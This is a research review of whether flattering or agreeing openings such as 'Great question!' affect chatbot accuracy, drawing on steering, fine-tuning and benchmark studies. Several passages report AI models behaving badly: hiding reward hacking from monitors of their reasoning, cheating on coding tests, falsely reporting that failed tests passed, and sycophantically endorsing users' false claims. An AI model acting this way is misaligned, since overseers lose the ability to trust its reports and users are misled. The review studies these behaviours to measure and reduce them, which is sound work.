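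Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers tested whether a different change of style would do the same damage. They trained "cold" versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), ran this cold-training test on only two models.

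This control is good evidence against the idea that the quality of answers depends on pleasant wording. Training towards a neutral style presumably removed most of the friendly phrases along with the rest of the warmth, but two of the three models stayed about as accurate as their originals, and Llama-70B became slightly more accurate.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the opening phrase, because the rewriting changed whole replies. The warm rewrites may also have softened corrections or left out unwelcome facts, so the model may have learned from changes in content as well as tone. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They also asked for warmth in the system prompt, without changing the model's weights. Errors still rose, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by at most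 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

Author inference could plausibly explain the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues expected it because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns the wording may also learn the avoidance. If so, better training examples might teach warmth without the avoidance. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that ordinary warmth training also made models easier to talk into producing harmful content. They reduced the problem by making the users in the training conversations less agreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. Their result concerns safety, so it only hints that a model could learn to be warm without making more factual mistakes.

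### Training away the words but not the behaviour

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to penalise unwanted phrases directly. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, shows how this can go wrong. Google used the run to estimate the effect of training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

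During training, words about reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

If the 26% rise in these features means the model took 26% more shortcuts, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone searching the reasoning for words about hacking would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse.

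Google also did a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the lack of such mentions in the other run. It may not have caused the extra shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can encourage those whenever they earn a reward.

Training pressure on written reasoning does not always have this result. OpenAI's earlier paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that when the pressure was low, including a monitor of the reasoning in the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents. The strength of the training pressure therefore seems to matter, as well as what it penalises.

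The risk of penalizing a chatbot's opening phrase depends on whether the phrase reflects something the model is doing. "You're right" often does, because a model that writes it may already be set to accept the user's claim. A model trained not to write the phrase could still accept the same false claims, and the user would lose a useful warning. "Great question!" usually reflects nothing of this kind, so removing it may hide nothing from the user. Counting either phrase would show only whether the model had stopped writing it. To find out whether the training had reduced sycophantic agreement, developers would have to give the model false claims and count how many it endorsed, in any words.

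## Praise, agreement and emotion inside the network

Training a model to write in a different style can change its answers, but this does not show whether flattery and errors have the same internal cause. Researchers can look for a shared cause by recording the network's internal activity while the model praises or agrees, then altering that activity and seeing which behaviours change.

### Finding a direction and steering along it

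At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, written *h*. To find the pattern that goes with a behaviour, researchers collect a set of examples that show it, *D*⁺, and a set that do not, *D*⁻. They average the activity over each set and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

The result, *w*, is called a difference-in-means direction. If *h* had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) with praise and (1, 2) without it, *w* would be (4, 0), so only the first number would be related to praise. The replies with and without praise must otherwise be similar, because if those with praise were also longer, *w* would partly represent length.

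Multiplying *h* and *w* number by number and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the behaviour is present. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activity while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Steering is better evidence of a cause than a high score, because activity can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

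### Separating praise from agreement

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues built examples in which praise varied independently of whether the user was right. When the user wrongly believes that 18 − 12 is 5, some replies agree and add "You are brilliant," while others agree without the praise. When the user correctly says 6, a reply that praises the question and gives 6 contains both praise and genuine agreement.

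The user was introduced as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so praise for such a simple sum was clearly excessive. Some replies included a lukewarm remark instead, such as "That's a passable question", so that the praise direction would represent praise rather than any comment on the question. Eight other datasets covered simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 40 of 50 attempts when the user expressed no opinion.

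They then recorded the activity at the end of each reply. In Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, a simple score could detect praise by about layer 8, but genuine and sycophantic agreement were hard to tell apart until about layer 20.

The angles between the directions show the same pattern. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, then moved somewhat closer after layer 30. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout.

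Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results. In its early layers, the method recognised disagreement almost perfectly but correctly labelled only 58% of sycophantic agreement and 49% of genuine agreement, which is little better than guessing between the two. In the late layers, it correctly labelled 93% of sycophantic agreement and 94% of genuine agreement. The early layers therefore seem to represent whether the reply agrees with the user, and the later ones also seem to represent something related to whether the user is right. The later layers may partly be representing whether the reply itself is true, since a sycophantic reply such as "18-12 = 5" is also false.

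The angles followed the same pattern in three more models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

### Changing one without the other

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three models along each direction, one layer at a time, and measured all three behaviours. This table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
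|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

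In the two Qwen models, steering praise changed agreement by less than half a point. Praise and agreement were less cleanly separated in Llama, where steering praise changed one kind of agreement by 7.9 points. That was slightly more than the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement. But steering praise changed praise itself about five times as much as it changed that kind of agreement.

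For a harder test, the researchers used 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA and this time kept questions that the model might get wrong. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with the user's misinformation. Strong steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed this to 45.3% or 52.7%, depending on the sign. Steering praise either up or down gave 50.0%, about five more replies than before steering. The paper's selectivity score implies that praise itself changed by about 14 points. Because agreement had room to rise or fall, this is the study's best evidence that the praise signal does not control agreement.

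The researchers also used SYCON-Bench, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in about a quarter of a turn earlier but did not change how much it praised the user. They did not report whether steering praise would make the model give in sooner.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B with a direction computed by subtracting its average activity before agreement from its average activity before disagreement. Agreement with whatever the user said about matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, fell by 89%, but agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. The model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. An intervention against sycophancy can therefore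 make a model less likely to confirm true claims, and a test that uses only false claims would not detect this.

### What easy questions leave open

The model already answered almost every arithmetic and factual question correctly without steering, so these tests could not have shown praise improving its answers. Agreement is also an incomplete measure of accuracy. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model changes its answer from 6 to 7, it has made an error without agreeing.

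The measure of praise was also narrow. The researchers made the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier rated the result as negative, neutral or positive. This measures how readily the model flatters people when made to describe them, but not how often it opens with praise or how well it answers afterwards. In a later paper, Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced a benchmark of excessive praise and found that most such praise was for what users had produced, not for the users themselves. "Great question!" is closer to praise for what a user has produced.

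These results make it less likely that a single internal "sycophancy" signal produces both praise and agreement. They do not show how four words of praise affect a model's solution to a hard problem.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to suggest the opposite. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent 171 emotions, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged the activity from the 50th token of each story onwards. The vector for an emotion was its average minus the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional text.

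These vectors affected what the model chose. The researchers asked it to pick between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with an equally rated one would win about 77% of them after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering.

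The vectors also affected sycophancy and reward hacking. Positive emotions such as "happy" and "loving" were linked to more sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model harsher. In the reward-hacking test, Claude had to write code to meet requirements it could not honestly satisfy. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it.

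An internal state can change a model's behaviour without any emotional words appearing in its reasoning or reply. When the researchers reduced "calm", Claude cheated more and wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a similar arrangement of emotions in the base model Gemma 2 27B. The vectors responded to emotional passages but rarely peaked on the name of the emotion. Among the passages with the strongest responses, 148 came from documents that contained the name, and the response peaked on it in only nine of them. Hollowell did not test whether the vectors affected the model's behaviour.

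### How far words move these states

Steering and prompting are closely related. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both as ways to change how probable a hidden concept is, given the text so far. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a prompt as steering whose strength varies from token to token, whereas ordinary steering often adds the same vector at every token. So emotional words could in principle have the same effects as an emotion vector, if they changed the model's internal activity enough.

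Text does affect these vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message about an anniversary party, in which the user's marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The rest of the message was identical, but "happy" activation in the later layers still differed as Claude processed it, and the difference was large just before the reply. However, the changed word conveyed an important fact about the user's life rather than an empty pleasantry.

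In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared how much a related state changed naturally with how much steering was needed to change behaviour. They found a direction for a task going badly by comparing stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, none of which mentioned cheating. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so the model could pass only by cheating.

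In the ten turns before the model cheated, its activity along this direction rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of its activity. The main steering experiments added or subtracted 25%, about ten times the natural rise. On a task where the model normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting 12.5% cut the rate to 83%, and subtracting 25% cut it to 39%. Subtracting a direction for desperation or for the task being impossible reduced cheating less.

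Subtracting 50% stopped the cheating entirely, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. Strong enough steering can therefore produce effects that are poor evidence of how the model normally works. The smaller, natural rise helped predict cheating in Qwen, but GPT-OSS-20B's activity did not distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison with emotional wording. It identifies two axes in a network's activity, one for pleasantness (valence) and one for intensity (arousal). In one test, Llama 3.1-8B matched the user's stated political opinion 78% of the time without steering. Steering arousal by −0.30 reduced this to 61%, and steering it by +0.30 raised it to 84%. Steering valence by −0.30 reduced agreement to 47%, but on another set of questions,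 steering valence in either direction reduced agreement.

When the researchers instead added negative emotional sentences to prompts, the largest shift was −0.11 in valence and −0.07 in arousal. That was much smaller than the steering, which they also repeated at every layer. The sentence that produced this shift still increased refusals by 30%, so even a small shift may affect some behaviours, or the sentence may have increased refusals in some other way.

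Steering Llama along these axes seems to have very little effect on its mathematics. Steering by up to 0.10 kept its accuracy on competition problems within 1% of the original 39.2%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that emotional sentences rarely changed accuracy much. However, nobody seems to have measured how far opening a reply with "Great question!" shifts a model's activations along these axes.

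### Does reducing sycophancy reduce accuracy?

If a sycophantic state helped a model answer well, suppressing it should make the model less accurate. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) seems at first to support this. Chen and colleagues found directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination in two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the models on data that strengthened these traits, then subtracted the directions while the models wrote. This reduced the traits, but it could also lower scores on the MMLU exam.

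They also tried adding the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights had to change less to produce it. This method also limited the growth of unwanted traits, with little or no loss on MMLU. The losses from the first method therefore probably came from altering the network's activity as it answered, rather than from losing any benefit of sycophancy.

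Other results fit this explanation. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering only selected parts of the network that control style generally lowered MMLU scores less than steering more broadly. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for a sceptic and a judge reduced sycophancy without causing errors on 16 factual questions, though 16 questions are far too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

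Steering during training can still have side effects that MMLU does not measure. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that this steering changed which requests models refused, and that the size of the change depended on the trait.

### A cause and its symptom

The results for praise and emotion are compatible if a warm internal state makes both praise and agreement more likely. They would then often appear together, even if writing the praise had no effect on the agreement. Steering the state could change both, while steering only the praise direction would change just the praise. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither group of researchers measured the overlap between the praise direction and the emotion vectors.

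Some of the emotional state is present before the reply begins. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors at the last token before Claude's reply and compared them with the average over its first 20 tokens. The correlation was 0.87, versus 0.59 for measurements at the end of the user's message. They used only eight prompts, but the result suggests that a warm opening partly reflects earlier activity in the network.

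If a model has no reasoning trace, blocking an opening such as "Great question!" doesn't change the activity the model has already computed from the prompt. Every later token can still draw on that activity, so the reply loses only what the phrase itself would have added. Steering, by contrast, can change the activity throughout the reply, so a large effect from steering does not imply a large effect from the phrase.

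Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them.

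## What happens when flattering openings are removed

The effect of removing an opening depends on how often the model writes it and how much it changes what follows. Hardly anyone has measured how much praise changes the rest of an answer, but researchers now have reasonable estimates of how often chatbots praise people too much.

### How common excessive praise is

In June 2026, Vennemeyer and colleagues published a benchmark with 13,200 test cases. In each case, a user with a known background gives the model a moral argument, an answer to an exam-style question, or a statement that sounds profound but means very little ("Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena").

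A language model goes through the reply sentence by sentence and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. The total is the observed praise, *P*. The praise the user deserves, *W*, depends on the quality of the contribution, *V*, and the quality one would expect from that user, *E*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big), \qquad X = \max(0,\; P - W).$$

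The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so deserved praise has an upper limit. *X* is the excess praise, which is zero when a reply contains too little praise. The researchers calculate *X* separately for praise of the person, their effort and their work, then take a weighted sum. They fitted the constants and weights to human judgments of whether the praise in a reply was excessive.

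With invented constants α = 2, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 4, a five-year-old with an expected score of 0.1 who gets a sum right deserves praise of 1.66, while an engineer with an expected score of 0.9 deserves 0.34 for the same answer. Praise of strength 1 would exceed what the engineer deserves by 0.66 but would not be excessive for the child.

The score ranks a reply that people judged excessive above one that they did not about 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 70% when the researchers asked it to judge the replies directly. This table shows how often the benchmark detected excessive praise, including when the user added "What do you think?" to the same contribution.

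| Model | All replies | Contribution only | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The two kinds of prompt were equally common, so the overall figure, which comes first in each row, should be the average of the other two. This holds for three of the models, but GPT-5.4's other two figures average 11.2%, so its overall figure of 15.1% may be a mistake.

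Excessive praise depended much more on the subject than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. The rate on moral reasoning was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. Human annotators found the same pattern in Claude's replies but a smaller contrast, with excessive praise in 29.6% on moral reasoning and 5.7% on chemistry. Anthropic's count of a broader set of sycophantic behaviours, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog in May 2026, also varied by subject. Such behaviour appeared in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

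These figures limit how much accuracy a model could lose if it stopped praising people excessively. If such praise appeared in 1% of chemistry replies and made those replies 10 percentage points more accurate, removing it would lower overall chemistry accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Praise is common mainly on questions without an answer key, so any real loss would probably be in judged quality.

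The benchmark counts praise anywhere in a reply, so it does not measure how often replies open with "Great question!" Its overall rates are also not estimates for everyday use, because its users offer answers and opinions, which invite evaluation more than an ordinary question does, and more than half of the test cases come from the subjects where praise is most common.

Users also lose very little information about their work when this praise is removed, because the amount they receive only weakly reflects the amount they deserve. When the researchers grouped GPT-5.4's replies by how much praise the user deserved, the average amount deserved rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, while the amount given only quadrupled.

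### Ways to remove an opening

The safest method for accuracy is to delete the opening after the model has finished writing, because the rest of the reply stays the same. In a long conversation, the developer must also decide whether to keep the original or the edited reply in the history. Editing the history could affect later replies. But when Li and colleagues replaced entire earlier replies with "Acknowledged.", scores rose slightly, so removing a few polite words is unlikely to do much harm. A filter that deletes openings could also remove useful content, such as the warning in "Great question, but this drug isn't safe for children", if it deleted the whole first sentence.

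Blocking sets the probability of certain tokens to zero as the model writes and scales up the rest, so the model has to start another way. Suppose a model begins 30% of its replies with "Great question", 10% with "Good question", 5% with "Excellent question" and the rest without praise. Blocking "Great" as the first word multiplies the other probabilities by 1/0.7, so "Good question" rises to 14.3% and "Excellent question" to 7.1%. The model still opens with praise in 21.4% of replies, down from 45%.

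Blocking can also produce odd text. Banning "Great" would affect an answer that should begin with "Great Britain", and banning "question" after "Great" might lead to "Great point". Discarding any reply that opens with praise and generating another avoids both problems but takes more computation. Researchers do not seem to have measured how either method of removing praise changes accuracy.

An instruction such as "Don't flatter the user" can affect the opening, the rest of the reply and any reasoning trace. If the answers improve, the missing praise may not be the reason, because the instruction may also have made the model more willing to criticise. Instructions also lengthen the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents. Developers had removed repeated instructions and examples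 from those prompts and simplified the tool descriptions, so the result doesn't measure the effect of one sentence about flattery, but a long list of forbidden phrases could do some harm.

In some models, steering can reduce praise with almost no change in agreement, but Buchan found that steering against agreement can also make a model less likely to confirm true claims.

Retraining can affect the entire reply. Training a model towards a neutral style need not reduce its accuracy, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their "cold" models. But when Google penalised certain words in a reasoning trace, the words became rarer while the behaviour they described did not.

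### Removing praise in practice

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

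In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) obtained both versions of the prompt. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the line about the user's vibe, which many people had suspected, had not caused the problem.

The likely cause was a set of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the small group of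 users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI ran before release checked for sycophancy.

OpenAI says the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but it published no figures and did not report whether the model's answers became more or less accurate after the prompt change or the rollback. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the value of flattering openings. It does show that deleting them would not have been enough, because the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

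Anthropic has instructed Claude to avoid particular openings since at least 2024. It began publishing Claude's system prompts that August, and the first ones were dated July 12 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, those prompts included an instruction to avoid filler such as "Certainly!", "Of course!" and "Great!"

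In 2025, Anthropic added a rule to Claude Sonnet 4's system prompt against starting a reply by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent" or anything else positive. Breunig (2025) called this a quick fix inspired by OpenAI's trouble a month earlier, which came too late for Anthropic to change the new model's training. He argued that companies use the system prompt for such fixes until the next round of training makes them unnecessary.

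The later prompts fit this account. The prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.1 contains the rule, but the ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 don't. Anthropic may have dropped the rule for another reason, so this doesn't prove that training had solved the problem.

A model may also replace forbidden flattery with something similar. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one user reported that after many instructions against sycophancy, ChatGPT stopped opening with "that's a sharp observation" and began opening with promises of a "straight to the point" answer or a "no bs version". Another user replied that this was flattery for people who don't like to think they can be flattered. A third said that GPT-5 had replaced obvious praise with awkward attempts to relate every topic to the user's profession.

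These are only anecdotes, but Anthropic's recent rules address similar phrases. The tone section in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because they sound disingenuous, but it doesn't ban opening with praise. Anthropic had already used the same rule for Claude Fable 5.1, as Willison (2026) reported that September in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Anthropic has not linked these words to the earlier ban on praise. Still, whatever replaces a banned phrase is worth checking, because it could affect the answer differently.

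OpenAI now gives developers sample instructions for tone, including one to state the answer directly, acknowledge the specific problem a user reports and "omit generic praise". To shorten replies, it suggests first cutting introductions, repetition and generic reassurance, while keeping the facts and caveats the user needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also includes a prompt that lists stock phrases to avoid. OpenAI gives no figures for how any of these instructions affects accuracy.

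The main drawback of removing praise may be that some people miss it. One Hacker News user, who wanted help with tasks such as planning trips, missed GPT-4o's warmth and did not care about small gains in precision.

### Removing agreement

An opening like "You're right" can warn readers that a chatbot wrote the answer. One Hacker News user who knows cryptography often has to question people about gibberish that a chatbot wrote for them. When a reply begins "You are absolutely right that...", the user knows that it came from the chatbot too and stops doubting their own understanding. Deleting the phrase would remove that warning without correcting the answer.

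Developers therefore need to change whether the model agrees with users, which matters more than its wording. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.1 had separate instructions for this, including one that told Claude to think carefully before accepting a user's correction, since users also make mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a different approach in *Ask Don't Tell*, which was to change the user's message before the model answers it. The researchers took yes-or-no questions about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine, and rewrote each one as a statement ("X is true"), a belief ("I believe...") and a conviction ("I am convinced..."), in positive and negative forms. They also attributed some of the beliefs and convictions to "the user" instead of "I". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to each version, and two other models scored the replies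 for sycophancy.

Questions led to almost no sycophancy, and the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among those versions, sycophancy rose with the user's certainty and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The models seem to defer more when the user sounds more committed to a position. But a neutral question contains no opinion to defer to, so some of the gap may come from how the judges recognised sycophancy.

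AISI then tried turning statements into questions automatically. In one version, a separate model rewrote the message, and the answering model received only the question. In the other, a single model had to restate the message as a question before answering it. Both versions reduced sycophancy considerably more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and using a separate model worked best.

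In the one-model version, the model restates the issue as a question before answering, so its reply opens with "Is X true?" where it might have opened with "You're right." This is a rare example of an opening designed to improve the reply. The question probably helps because it leaves out the user's opinion, though the instruction to rephrase could also have its own effect.

This test used single messages written for the experiment, on subjects without a clear right answer, so it does not show that rewording improves accuracy. Rewording could also remove signs of distress that the user may want the model to notice, as when "I'm convinced my friends hate me" becomes "Do this person's friends hate them?" AISI notes that some validation may be appropriate in real conversations.

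### Removing statements about the task

Coding agents often write short messages between actions, such as "I'll check the login code first, then run the tests". OpenAI calls these preambles. They tell the user what is happening and may affect whether the agent finishes the job.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* advises developers who are moving to its standard setup to remove instructions that ask for plans, preambles or status updates, because these can make the model stop before it has finished. The guide also says that developers can ask GPT-5.3-Codex for preambles, unlike earlier Codex models, and that OpenAI tuned the model to acknowledge the request in one sentence and give a plan in one or two more before it uses any tools.

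To prevent early stopping, the software labels each of the model's messages as either commentary or a final answer. Developers must send these labels back with the conversation history, and OpenAI warns that performance can fall significantly if they don't, though it gives no figures. The guide doesn't explain why, but the model may treat an unlabelled progress message as the end of an earlier job and learn from the context to stop at the same point.

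This is stronger practical evidence that openings matter than any available for praise, although the harm comes from the model ending its work too soon. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 addresses the same problem with a sample prompt that tells the model not to stop after saying "Yes..." or proposing a plan.

Removing preambles also has risks, because a plan can contain decisions that later steps rely on, and a progress report may be the only place where the user can see that the agent has misunderstood the task. Leaving a false report such as "Fixed!" in the history does harm, but so can deleting a true report of a failure, as Pakhomov and colleagues found. Developers should therefore delete only the text that carries no information. OpenAI takes roughly this approach. It treats "Good catch", "Aha" and "Got it" as unwanted habits but still wants updates that report results and next steps.

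### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would give a model the same questions under five conditions. Each question would include the user's suggested answer, so that the model has a claim to agree with, and half of these answers would be wrong.

| Condition | How the reply begins |
|---|---|
| No opening | With the substance; the software discards any reply that begins with framing text and tries again |
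| Supplied praise | "Great question!" |
| Neutral filler | A phrase with the same number of tokens, such as "My reply:" |
| Supplied agreement | "You're right." |
| Spontaneous opening | However the model chooses |

"The answer is" would be a poor filler because it could make the model skip its working. The researchers should also use several phrases in each condition, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd wording. They should remove every opening before anyone grades the answer.

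Comparing praise with filler would isolate the effect of the praise's meaning, and comparing filler with no opening would show whether a few extra tokens help. The researchers should report agreement with correct and incorrect suggestions separately. Comparing the spontaneous opening with no opening would show what a company would gain or lose by blocking framing text.

The experiment should include models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. With reasoning on, the researchers would generate one trace per question and reuse it in all five conditions, placing the opening after the trace. An effect that appeared only with reasoning off would suggest that the opening changes how the model works out the answer. The researchers would need models that let them supply the opening, which excludes some of the best closed ones. Token probabilities are also unavailable for GPT-6 when reasoning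 is on, so outsiders would have to collect many replies to estimate how often it opens with praise.

Small effects require many questions. Suppose accuracy is *p*₁ in one condition and *p*₂ in another, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each condition uses different questions, the number it needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

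The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. To detect a rise from 80% to 81%, *n* must be about 25,000 in each condition.

Using the same questions in both conditions is much more efficient, because only the answers that change between right and wrong provide information about the difference. If *d* is the share of answers that change and δ is the difference in accuracy, the number of questions is

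$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

If 6% of answers change and the net gain is one point, about 4,700 questions are enough to detect it. The opening would then correct about 165 answers and spoil about 118. If the researchers found no difference, the 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to +0.7 points, so they could rule out a one-point effect in either direction.

The 6% figure for changed answers is an assumption. Models choose tokens partly at random, so some answers would change even if the researchers ran the same condition twice. If 12% changed, the experiment would need about 9,400 questions. A small trial with two identical conditions would give a better estimate. The researchers should also choose their main comparison in advance, preferably praise against filler. If they treated four comparisons as equally important and used a standard correction for multiple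 tests, they would need about 6,700 questions instead of 4,700.

Questions with known answers would still not cover the subjects where chatbots praise people most. A second part of the experiment could use requests for moral or personal advice, with researchers removing the openings before people rate the replies. Retraining would need a separate test, because a retrained model may write a different answer even when it begins with the same words.
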